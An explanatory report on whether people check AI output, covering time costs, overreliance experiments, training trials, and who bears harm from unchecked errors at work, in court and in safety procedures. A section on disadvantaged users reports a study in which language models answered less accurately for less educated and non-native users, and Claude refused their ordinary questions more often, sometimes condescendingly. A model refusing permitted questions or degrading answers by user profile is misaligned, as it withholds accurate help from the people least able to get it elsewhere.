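Checking takes time, and people often use AI to save time. Whether it is worth checking depends partly on how long the task would take without AI. The figures in this example are invented:

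| | Experienced accountant | New hire |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a tax memo without AI | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Getting a draft from AI | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Checking the draft properly | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Time saved with checking | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time saved without checking | 25 minutes | 115 minutes |

The new hire and the accountant both save time even if they check the draft, but checking uses up about four fifths of the saving. It takes the new hire 90 minutes and the accountant only 20. The new hire is therefore more tempted to skip the check, and is also less likely to notice an error by reading. If the accountant needed 30 minutes to check the draft, it would be faster to write the memo herself.

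Participants in Lee and colleagues' survey generally felt that AI reduced the work of finding information but added the work of verifying it. One said that fitting AI-written code to his existing code "was more effort than just doing it myself in the end". A lawyer complained about the time it took to verify laws, which the AI tended to make up.

Even so, respondents said AI reduced the effort of evaluating and quality checking in 55% of the tasks where this was relevant, and increased it in 16%. This is hard to interpret, because people may find evaluation easier when they do less of it.

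Lack of time was also not the most common reason for not thinking critically:

| Reason | Participants who gave it, out of 319 |
|---|---|
| Trusting or relying on the AI | 83 |
| Not knowing how to improve the output | 72 |
| Not being able to judge the output | 58 |
| The task was trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| It was someone else's job | 11 |

In other surveys, too, time was an obstacle for some people but not the main one. Warren and colleagues' respondents were neutral, on average, about whether fact-checking takes too much time, and about a fifth of F-Secure's respondents said checking takes too long. But people may not notice that they are short of time.

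Time pressure probably varies a lot between jobs. One participant in Lee and colleagues' survey worked in sales and risked losing his job if he missed a daily quota, so he used AI to save time and had little time to think about the result. The evidence for a difference between men and women is weaker. In the SurveyMonkey poll, 30% of women and 29% of men said AI creates more work for them, though that work could be many things besides checking.

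### Experiments with deadlines and rewards

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments with the same kind of puzzles. In one, about half of the 485 people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, about half of the 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table counts people as frequent users if they opened the chat for at least two puzzles.

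| Condition | Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | Frequent users' accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 74.6% | 20.4% | 46.9% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| No rewards or feedback | 80.0% | 26.8% | 42.4% |
| Rewards and feedback | 57.7% | 40.6% | 64.2% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but they didn't follow wrong advice more often. This seems to count against time pressure as an explanation for overreliance.

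However, the time limit may have made people who answered in time more willing to accept wrong advice, which these figures don't show. People under time pressure followed right advice much less often (67.4%, compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time before entering an answer. If that also happened when the advice was wrong, they should have followed wrong advice less often too, but that rate hardly fell. The difference between the effects on following right and wrong advice wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

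Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. With them, people rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, though they still accepted more than half of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong rather than just more suspicious.

Since the same people received both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters because an employer can easily reward accuracy but can rarely tell workers within seconds that the AI has misled them. The feedback also showed participants that the AI was often wrong. People using a more reliable chatbot would take much longer to notice its mistakes.

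These experiments tested how people think through an answer, not whether they look it up. The online participants were told not to use other aids, and a puzzle about a bat and a ball doesn't need any. A deadline may do more harm when checking means opening documents, because a person with 30 seconds can do some arithmetic but can't read a court judgment.

Slowing people down may also help. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as making users wait for the AI's output reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which users must make their own decision before they see the AI's. Either approach would take up some of the time people hoped to save.

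### Who gets encouragement and training

Managers seem more likely to encourage men than women to use AI. In Lean In's poll, 37% of men and 30% of women said their managers had encouraged them. The gap was larger among entry-level employees in the *Women in the Workplace* report, at 33% of men and 21% of women (McKinsey, 2026).

A manager can encourage staff to use a chatbot without teaching them how it fails, and those who get only encouragement may use AI more without checking it any better. If men receive more encouragement than women but no more training, they could make more errors as a result. These figures also don't show how training varies with age and income.

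Differences in training between countries are much larger, as the Melbourne study's figures for Nigeria and Germany show.

### What a short lesson can do

A randomised trial can separate the effect of training from the effect of who signs up for it. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tested a short lesson with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. This group is useful to study because many AI experiments attract graduates or admit only graduates.

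One group watched an animation about what ChatGPT can and can't do with health questions, another saw the same messages as images, and a third had no lesson. Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

| Average score | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask riskier questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
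| Intention to ask less risky questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animated lesson made people more selective about how they used ChatGPT. For example, those who watched it were less willing to ask ChatGPT to interpret a blood test result, but just as willing to ask what a blood test measures. Such a lesson is better than a general warning, which might discourage both uses.

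In the trial, the lesson's effect on riskier questions did not differ significantly by gender, age or health literacy. If the lesson works about equally well for everyone, unequal access to training would matter more than differences in how people respond to it. But the trial may have been too small to detect modest differences between groups.

The trial measured what people intended to ask ChatGPT, not whether they checked its answers. Participants had just learned which questions were risky, so some may have given the responses they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who no longer asks ChatGPT to interpret a test result avoids its mistakes on that question without checking anything. The trial doesn't show whether people became better at catching errors in answers to the questions they still ask.

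The feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment was closer to training in that skill, because participants could practise and learn from their mistakes. They rejected more wrong advice, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of the money, or show whether the improvement would last once the feedback stopped.

### When training increases use

AI training may lead people to trust and use AI more, and so let more errors through, even if it also improves their checking. Trained employees in the Melbourne study reported both more care and more lapses, which is consistent with this.

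Training can lower trust, as Ayre and colleagues' lesson did. The effect probably depends largely on the content. A course on writing better prompts may leave people impressed by what AI can do, while a lesson on its failures may make them warier. People who already trust AI may also be more likely to sign up for workplace courses, which would make training appear to raise trust.

The objection that training may increase use is stronger. Suppose an employee uses 100 AI answers a month, of which 5 are wrong. Before training, she checks 40% of the answers and catches half of the errors in those she checks, so 4 errors get through. After training, she checks 60% and catches 60% of the errors in them, so 3.2 would get through if she used AI as much as before. But if she now uses 125 answers a month, 4 errors get through again, so the 25% rise in use cancels out the improvement in checking. At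 150 answers, 4.8 get through.

The training may still help, because she would have made some mistakes in the extra work herself. People without AI got more than half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles wrong. Training could also lower the AI's error rate if she learns to give it better instructions or to avoid using it for tasks it does badly. She will make fewer mistakes overall if the AI's remaining errors are fewer than the ones she would have made herself.

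An employer introducing a course could measure its effect by training a randomly chosen half of its staff three months before the rest. During those months, it could record how often each half uses AI, which outputs they check and how many planted errors they catch. With a large enough staff, it could also compare men with women, or new hires with managers, before and after the training.

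## Who bears the harm when errors go unchecked

A wrong answer may harm the person who relies on it or somebody else. A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot may lose her vote. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing can harm a client who never used the chatbot. In cases like the lawyer's, we can't tell who is harmed just from knowing who fails to check.

### Two cases

Court records from 2026 include unchecked AI errors that harmed the people who relied on them and others that harmed someone else. Many people who relied on invented cases while representing themselves received a warning from the judge. When a Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer after an error involving AI, the plaintiffs lost their lawyer over a mistake they hadn't made.

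Unchecked output can also harm the colleagues of the person who generated it. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) describes a qualitative researcher whose manager, without asking, had ChatGPT turn the researcher's findings into tables and a discussion section. The results were wrong, and the researcher felt "gaslit" and angry.

One error can hurt both the user and someone else. A person who cites invented cases in a court filing may lose credibility with the judge, while the other side pays someone to look them up. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), health care providers complained about patients who brought them long AI-generated reports diagnosing their problems from fitness-tracker data. A patient who believes such a report may get the wrong treatment, and the doctor loses time reading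 it.

People subject to official decisions are probably in the weakest position. If an official relies on a faulty AI summary of a benefits file, the claimant may lose the money without ever learning that AI was involved. (This is a hypothetical example.)

### The argument that disadvantaged people are hurt most

It is natural to worry that differences in checking put most of the harm on people who are already badly off. The argument has four premises:

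1. Disadvantaged people get more wrong answers from AI.
2. They check fewer of the answers.
3. They catch fewer errors when they do check.
4. They are less able to absorb the loss from an error that gets through.

The first three concern how many errors get through, and the fourth how much each one hurts. Even if all four are true, disadvantaged people may let fewer errors through in total because they use AI less, as Pew found for lower-income Americans. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

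| | Lower-income user | Higher-income user |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used in a month | 50 | 150 |
| Error rate | 7% | 5% |
| Share of errors that checking stops | 20% | 40% |
| Errors let through | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Loss, at $20 per error | $56 | $90 |
| Monthly income | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Loss as a share of income | 2.8% | 1.1% |

The higher-income user lets through more errors and loses more money, but the lower-income user loses a larger share of her income. Counting only errors would make the higher-income user appear worse off.

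#### Do they get more wrong answers?

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user that varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. Of the questions, 817 targeted common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

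On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than when given no user biography. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where Claude did significantly worse for less educated users but the small drop for GPT-4 could have been chance. The largest drop overall was for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. On the misconception questions, Claude was also less accurate for women than for men, averaged across users from the United States, Iran and China.

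Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which count against accuracy just as wrong answers do. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. Sometimes it told them the question was outside their experience, and the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. A refusal withholds information but doesn't give people a false answer to rely on. GPT-4 almost never refused, so its lower accuracy on the misconception questions means it gave more wrong answers.

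The experiment's main weakness is that its users were invented. People seldom introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies may be caricatures. However, some chatbots now remember users' details from earlier conversations, which makes the setup more realistic than it was in 2024.

All three models are now far out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current ones. In the closest newer test, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how the quality of a user's English affects the response. They had an AI translate real requests written in Chinese into several English versions each, from very poor to excellent. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

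The researchers rated each request from 1 to 4 on aspects of fluency such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). For each aspect in their main analysis, one more point was associated with a response that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. So a request rated lowest on one aspect would get a response about 0.1 to 0.4 points worse than one rated highest. For comparison, using a model ten times as large raised the score by about 0.21 points.

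This only partly supports the first premise. The tasks were all writing tasks, such as drafting and editing, so a lower score could mean the writing was dull rather than false. Another AI scored the responses, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.55). Some of the poor translations may also have lost part of the original request, leaving the models less to work with.

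*Lost in Simulation*, a January 2026 study, also offers some evidence from real users. AI agents handling retail tasks succeeded less often for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. However, a failed task isn't necessarily an unnoticed error, since a customer usually knows when a refund hasn't gone through.

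Error rates vary by language as well as dialect. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites research in which models made more errors in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Burmese. It also describes a test in which models answered everyday questions about American culture accurately but did much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic.

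Models don't always do worse for disadvantaged users. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested two models on questions about drug side effects, using invented people. A small medical model was more accurate for people with little education or unstable housing than for those with postgraduate degrees or private insurance.

Such biases can also change quickly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how much more money AI models would invest when a person had an elite education. Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, the gap fell from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations for one OpenAI model and rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for a Claude model. These figures describe how AI judges people, not how accurately it answers them, but they suggest that a gap measured in 2024 may have changed since.

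The first premise is therefore probably true for people who use AI in a poorly supported language, and plausible for people who write weak English. For people with less education who write fluently, there is little evidence, and it is mixed.

#### Do they check less?

The best evidence on employees comes from the Melbourne study, in which younger, better-paid and AI-trained employees reported the most complacent or inappropriate use of AI. If people who are careless with AI at work also tend to be careless with it at home, those who let the most errors through often have good incomes.

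That finding is only a partial answer to the second premise, because the study's measure covers much more than failing to check. The study also covers only people with jobs, so it leaves out many of the poorest and most retired people. But the finding shows that we can't assume careless use is more common among disadvantaged people.

Advantaged people may also put themselves at greater risk. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* (Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 12,886 people in 21 Arab countries. People who had taken a course on AI had about three times the odds of using a chatbot for health care. Of all those who had used one for this purpose, 55% had sought information about taking medicines without consulting a doctor. Most respondents were young and university-educated, and the survey didn't cover whether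 anyone checked the advice or came to harm.

Blind people show even more clearly that people can be at a disadvantage and still check carefully. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI to work on spreadsheets. Screen readers, which turn on-screen content into speech or braille, go through a spreadsheet cell by cell, so users struggle to get an overview. Each participant either analysed inflation data for 162 countries or edited a marksheet for 100 students.

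All 12 participants checked the AI's work and said they never fully trusted it. They sorted columns, inspected cells, asked the same AI follow-up questions and drew on what they knew about the data. Nine gave the output to a second AI. All but one said they would ask a sighted person about visual tasks, such as making a chart.

Checking takes more effort for blind people. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind users said that verifying technical advice from online forums takes a long time because they must carry out each step carefully, interpret the result through the screen reader and often undo it if it fails. AI instructions sometimes made this worse by requiring them to click on something or use a shortcut that their screen reader didn't have. Asking a sighted person is often quicker, but it means giving up some independence.

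#### Do they catch fewer errors?

Perera and colleagues observed 18 AI errors, 15 of them in visual tasks. The errors included missing charts, wrong data points and cells in the wrong colour. Participants missed roughly half of the visual errors, even though they had all checked the output.

Some of the participants' checks may have made them more confident in a wrong result. Different AI models can make the same mistake, so a second model sometimes confirmed the first one's error. Participants also tended to trust tools that were well known and easy to use with a screen reader. One admitted to agreeing with such a tool even when its data was wrong. Ten of the 12 found it reassuring to read the AI's reasoning, but screen readers often skipped the button that displayed it.

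This is the most direct evidence for the third premise, though it rests on seven or eight missed errors and has no sighted comparison group. A sighted person would notice a missing chart at once, so a comparison is hardly necessary there, but it would be more useful for a wrong data point, which sighted people could easily miss too.

In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), blind people compared several apps that describe images or read text aloud, and the apps sometimes gave conflicting answers. A user who can't see the image then knows that at least one app is wrong but can't tell which one.

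For people with little education, the third premise is mostly an inference. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that models may spread misinformation to the people "least able to identify it", but they tested only the models. Knowing the subject helps doctors and programmers catch errors, and people with more schooling know more about some subjects, but not all. A plumber without a degree, for example, would catch a mistake about boilers that most professors would miss.

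#### Can they absorb less loss?

The fourth premise is the most plausible and the least studied. If a chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, those with savings can hire a lawyer or rent another flat, but those without savings may have nowhere to go. No study covered here measures how much harm AI errors do to people with different incomes.

People who represent themselves in court can lose more from an unchecked error than lawyers do, even though judges often order lawyers to pay money and mostly give self-represented people a warning. A lawyer who pays $3,000 goes on to the next case, but someone defending their home or custody of a child may have damaged the only case that matters to them.

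### Work passed on to colleagues

The four premises apply to people harmed by their own unchecked errors. At work, someone else often has to deal with those errors, and researchers have at least asked who does.

Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed 1,150 American employees and found that 41% recalled receiving a specific piece of workslop that affected their work, while 53% admitted to sending some. One in ten said that at least half of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful or of low quality. *Workslop*, which surveyed 962 American desk workers, found similar rates and estimated that recipients lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. People who trusted AI highly or whose employers encouraged its use were more likely to send workslop.

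Workslop includes more than errors. A report can be accurate and still waste the reader's time, so these figures don't measure how many false statements people pass on.

#### Who does the repairs

Managers seem to do more than their share of correcting colleagues' AI-reliant work. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), a survey of 2,078 American workers, found that 45% had fixed or redone a colleague's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. The rate was 38% among non-managers and 57% among managers and above. The company's press release reports rates of 53% for managers and between 61% and 65% for senior managers, directors, vice presidents and top executives.

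Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload* (2026) suggests that managers fix more AI mistakes because they are responsible for their team's results and because spotting the mistakes takes expertise. Another reason may be that they see more people's work. Someone who reviews ten colleagues' reports is more likely to have fixed at least one than someone who reviews two. The survey asked whether respondents had ever fixed such mistakes, so it doesn't show that managers spend more hours fixing them.

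Frequent AI users were also more likely to have repaired a colleague's work (59% of daily users, compared with 16% of people who don't use AI). They may work in teams that use AI more, or they may be better at recognising its output. Executives probably use AI more than junior staff, so rank may explain less of the difference between them than it appears to.

Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, reports that younger employees bear the biggest burden of rework. In its survey of 3,200 AI users at large companies, people aged 25 to 34 made up 46% of those with the most rework. The press release doesn't give their share of the whole sample, so we can't tell whether they were more likely than other users to be in that group.

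The two surveys also measured different work. Workday counted the time people spend correcting and verifying AI output, including their own, while Founder Reports asked about correcting a colleague's. A 28-year-old analyst who corrects her own drafts and a director who corrects the errors she missed would fit both results. Neither company's announcement gives correction rates by gender.

Managers also send workslop to their staff. According to The Decoder, 40% of workslop passed between peers, 18% went from staff to managers and 16% from managers to staff. In another survey, by the résumé company Zety, more than half of 1,000 American workers had received workslop from a manager or supervisor, HR Dive reports. The figures are compatible because a worker who has received workslop from her boss just once counts in the second survey, even if most of it comes from her peers.

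Junior staff may find it harder to send back poor AI work. Fortune (2025) quotes a project manager who received such work from her supervisor, felt uncomfortable confronting the supervisor and did the extra work herself. In Zety's survey, 49% of workers said they fix such problems themselves rather than reject the work or report it. An hour of repair may be a greater burden for a junior employee than for a director, who can return a bad report with a note.

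Some unchecked AI work doesn't need fixing. In a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. Most of the output may have been good enough, or nobody may have looked closely. Colleagues often can't tell which work to check. The Conversation reports that 61% of the employees in the Melbourne study had avoided revealing their use of AI, and 55% had passed off its output as their own.

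### Safety procedures and injured workers

An error in a safety procedure can do more harm than one in a slide deck, because a worker who follows the procedure can lose a hand. The main evidence is a September 2026 survey by TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, of 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reported the survey in November.

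Of the workers surveyed, 36% had come across AI-written safety documents that were out of date, too vague or missing a step needed to deal with a hazard. One in five had seen something go wrong as a result. The most common outcome was a near miss (11%), while 7% reported minor injuries and 3% serious ones. If the 3% is a share of everyone surveyed, it represents about 15 people. Several of them could have been describing the same accident, and the survey relied on workers' judgement that the document was the cause.

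Such mistakes can be hard to spot. A training presentation from Michigan Tech warns that the most dangerous AI-written safety drafts are mostly correct and confidently written but leave out something critical. For example, a procedure for clearing a jammed conveyor might tell the worker to switch it off but fail to mention locking the switch, so a colleague could turn it back on.

About half of the workers who could see how their employer produces safety documents said it uses generative AI to help write them. Whether anyone independently reviews the drafts depended on whom the researchers asked:

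| Role | Say AI-drafted safety documents get an independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Frontline workers might not know about a review that happens in an office. Safety professionals should know, since they would be the reviewers in many companies, yet their figure is the lowest. The leaders may be describing what their policy requires, or the safety professionals may work for different companies.

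#### Whom workers blame

The survey also included an experiment. Each respondent read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. Respondents were randomly told that a person had written the procedure, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed company leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The share who blamed either leadership or the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft.

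If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between any two is roughly 11 points. The 17-point gap between reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is therefore probably real, but the 7-point gap between unreviewed AI and human writing could be due to chance. Workers seem to object to the missing review more than to the AI. In the reviewed version, they may have shifted some of the blame to the reviewer.

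### Where harm has been measured by group

Very little of the evidence measures actual harm and compares groups.

| Kind of harm | Evidence by group |
|---|---|
| Repairing colleagues' AI work | Measured by rank, from workers' own reports |
| Court penalties | Measured for lawyers and people representing themselves, but only those who were caught |
| Injuries from AI-drafted safety documents | Witnesses' reports, with no rates by group |
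| Errors that blind users miss | Measured in 12 people, without recording any harm |
| Illness, lost money or lost votes, by income, education, age or gender | Inferred from error rates and habits |

The last row lists the harms that most concern people who make the four-premise argument. To measure them, researchers could ask a large sample whether acting on an AI answer in the past year had lost them money, harmed their health or made them miss a deadline, and how serious the harm was. People would leave out errors they never discovered, and those may be most common among the people who check least. Complaints to banks, clinics or election offices could supply some of the missing cases.

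### Who should be responsible

People disagree about whether responsibility for unchecked errors lies with the user, the employer or the developer of the AI.

The argument for making users responsible for checking is that they decide to rely on the answer and usually know best what is at stake. A chatbot can't distinguish a nurse's question about a drug dose from a novelist's. Professional rules also hold the user responsible, so a lawyer who signs a filing answers for every citation in it. Most users in F-Secure's poll agreed that checking was up to them.

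One objection to holding users responsible for errors they miss is that they need a fair chance to catch them. A blind user who tries several checks and still doesn't notice that a chart is missing hasn't been careless. Holding users responsible also does little for people harmed by someone else's reliance on AI, such as a worker injured because the person who drafted a procedure didn't read it carefully enough.

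Niederhoffer and colleagues call workslop a management failure. In their survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. People who felt competent with AI and in control of it were half as likely to create workslop. One of the researchers runs BetterUp, a coaching company that stands to gain if employers see this as a problem of culture and training. The survey also can't show that better management would reduce workslop, but employers do set the deadlines and decide who reviews what. A post on AI at work from the CDC, the American public health agency, calls for clear lines of responsibility when something goes wrong. Only 18% of the workers in TRADESAFE's survey said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents.

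Employers can reasonably say that they can't supervise hidden AI use when the errors are in a junior employee's emails. That defense is weak for safety procedures, because an employer issues those in its own name. The bigger limitation of holding employers responsible is that many of the people in the four-premise argument use AI at home, with no employer involved.

Only developers can fix some of the causes. If a model answers less accurately in Amharic, or its reasoning is behind a button that screen readers skip, users can't correct that by trying harder. Workday's head of product and technology complained that too many AI tools leave individual users to deal with questions of accuracy, though he was promoting his company's products as the alternative.

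A developer might argue that it can't foresee every use and that no model will be free of errors. Holding developers responsible for every mistake could also encourage more refusals, since the easiest way to avoid giving a wrong answer is to give none. In the 2024 experiment, Claude's refusals fell most heavily on less educated people with weak English. More refusals would protect those users from false answers but also deny them true ones.

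It seems most sensible to hold whoever can most easily prevent each kind of error responsible for it. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, so an invented citation is the lawyer's fault. A factory can have a qualified person sign every lockout procedure (the steps for cutting a machine's power and keeping it off), which the workers who follow the procedure can't arrange themselves. A developer can make a chart's errors detectable by screen reader for all blind users at once, which would help more than asking each user to be more careful.
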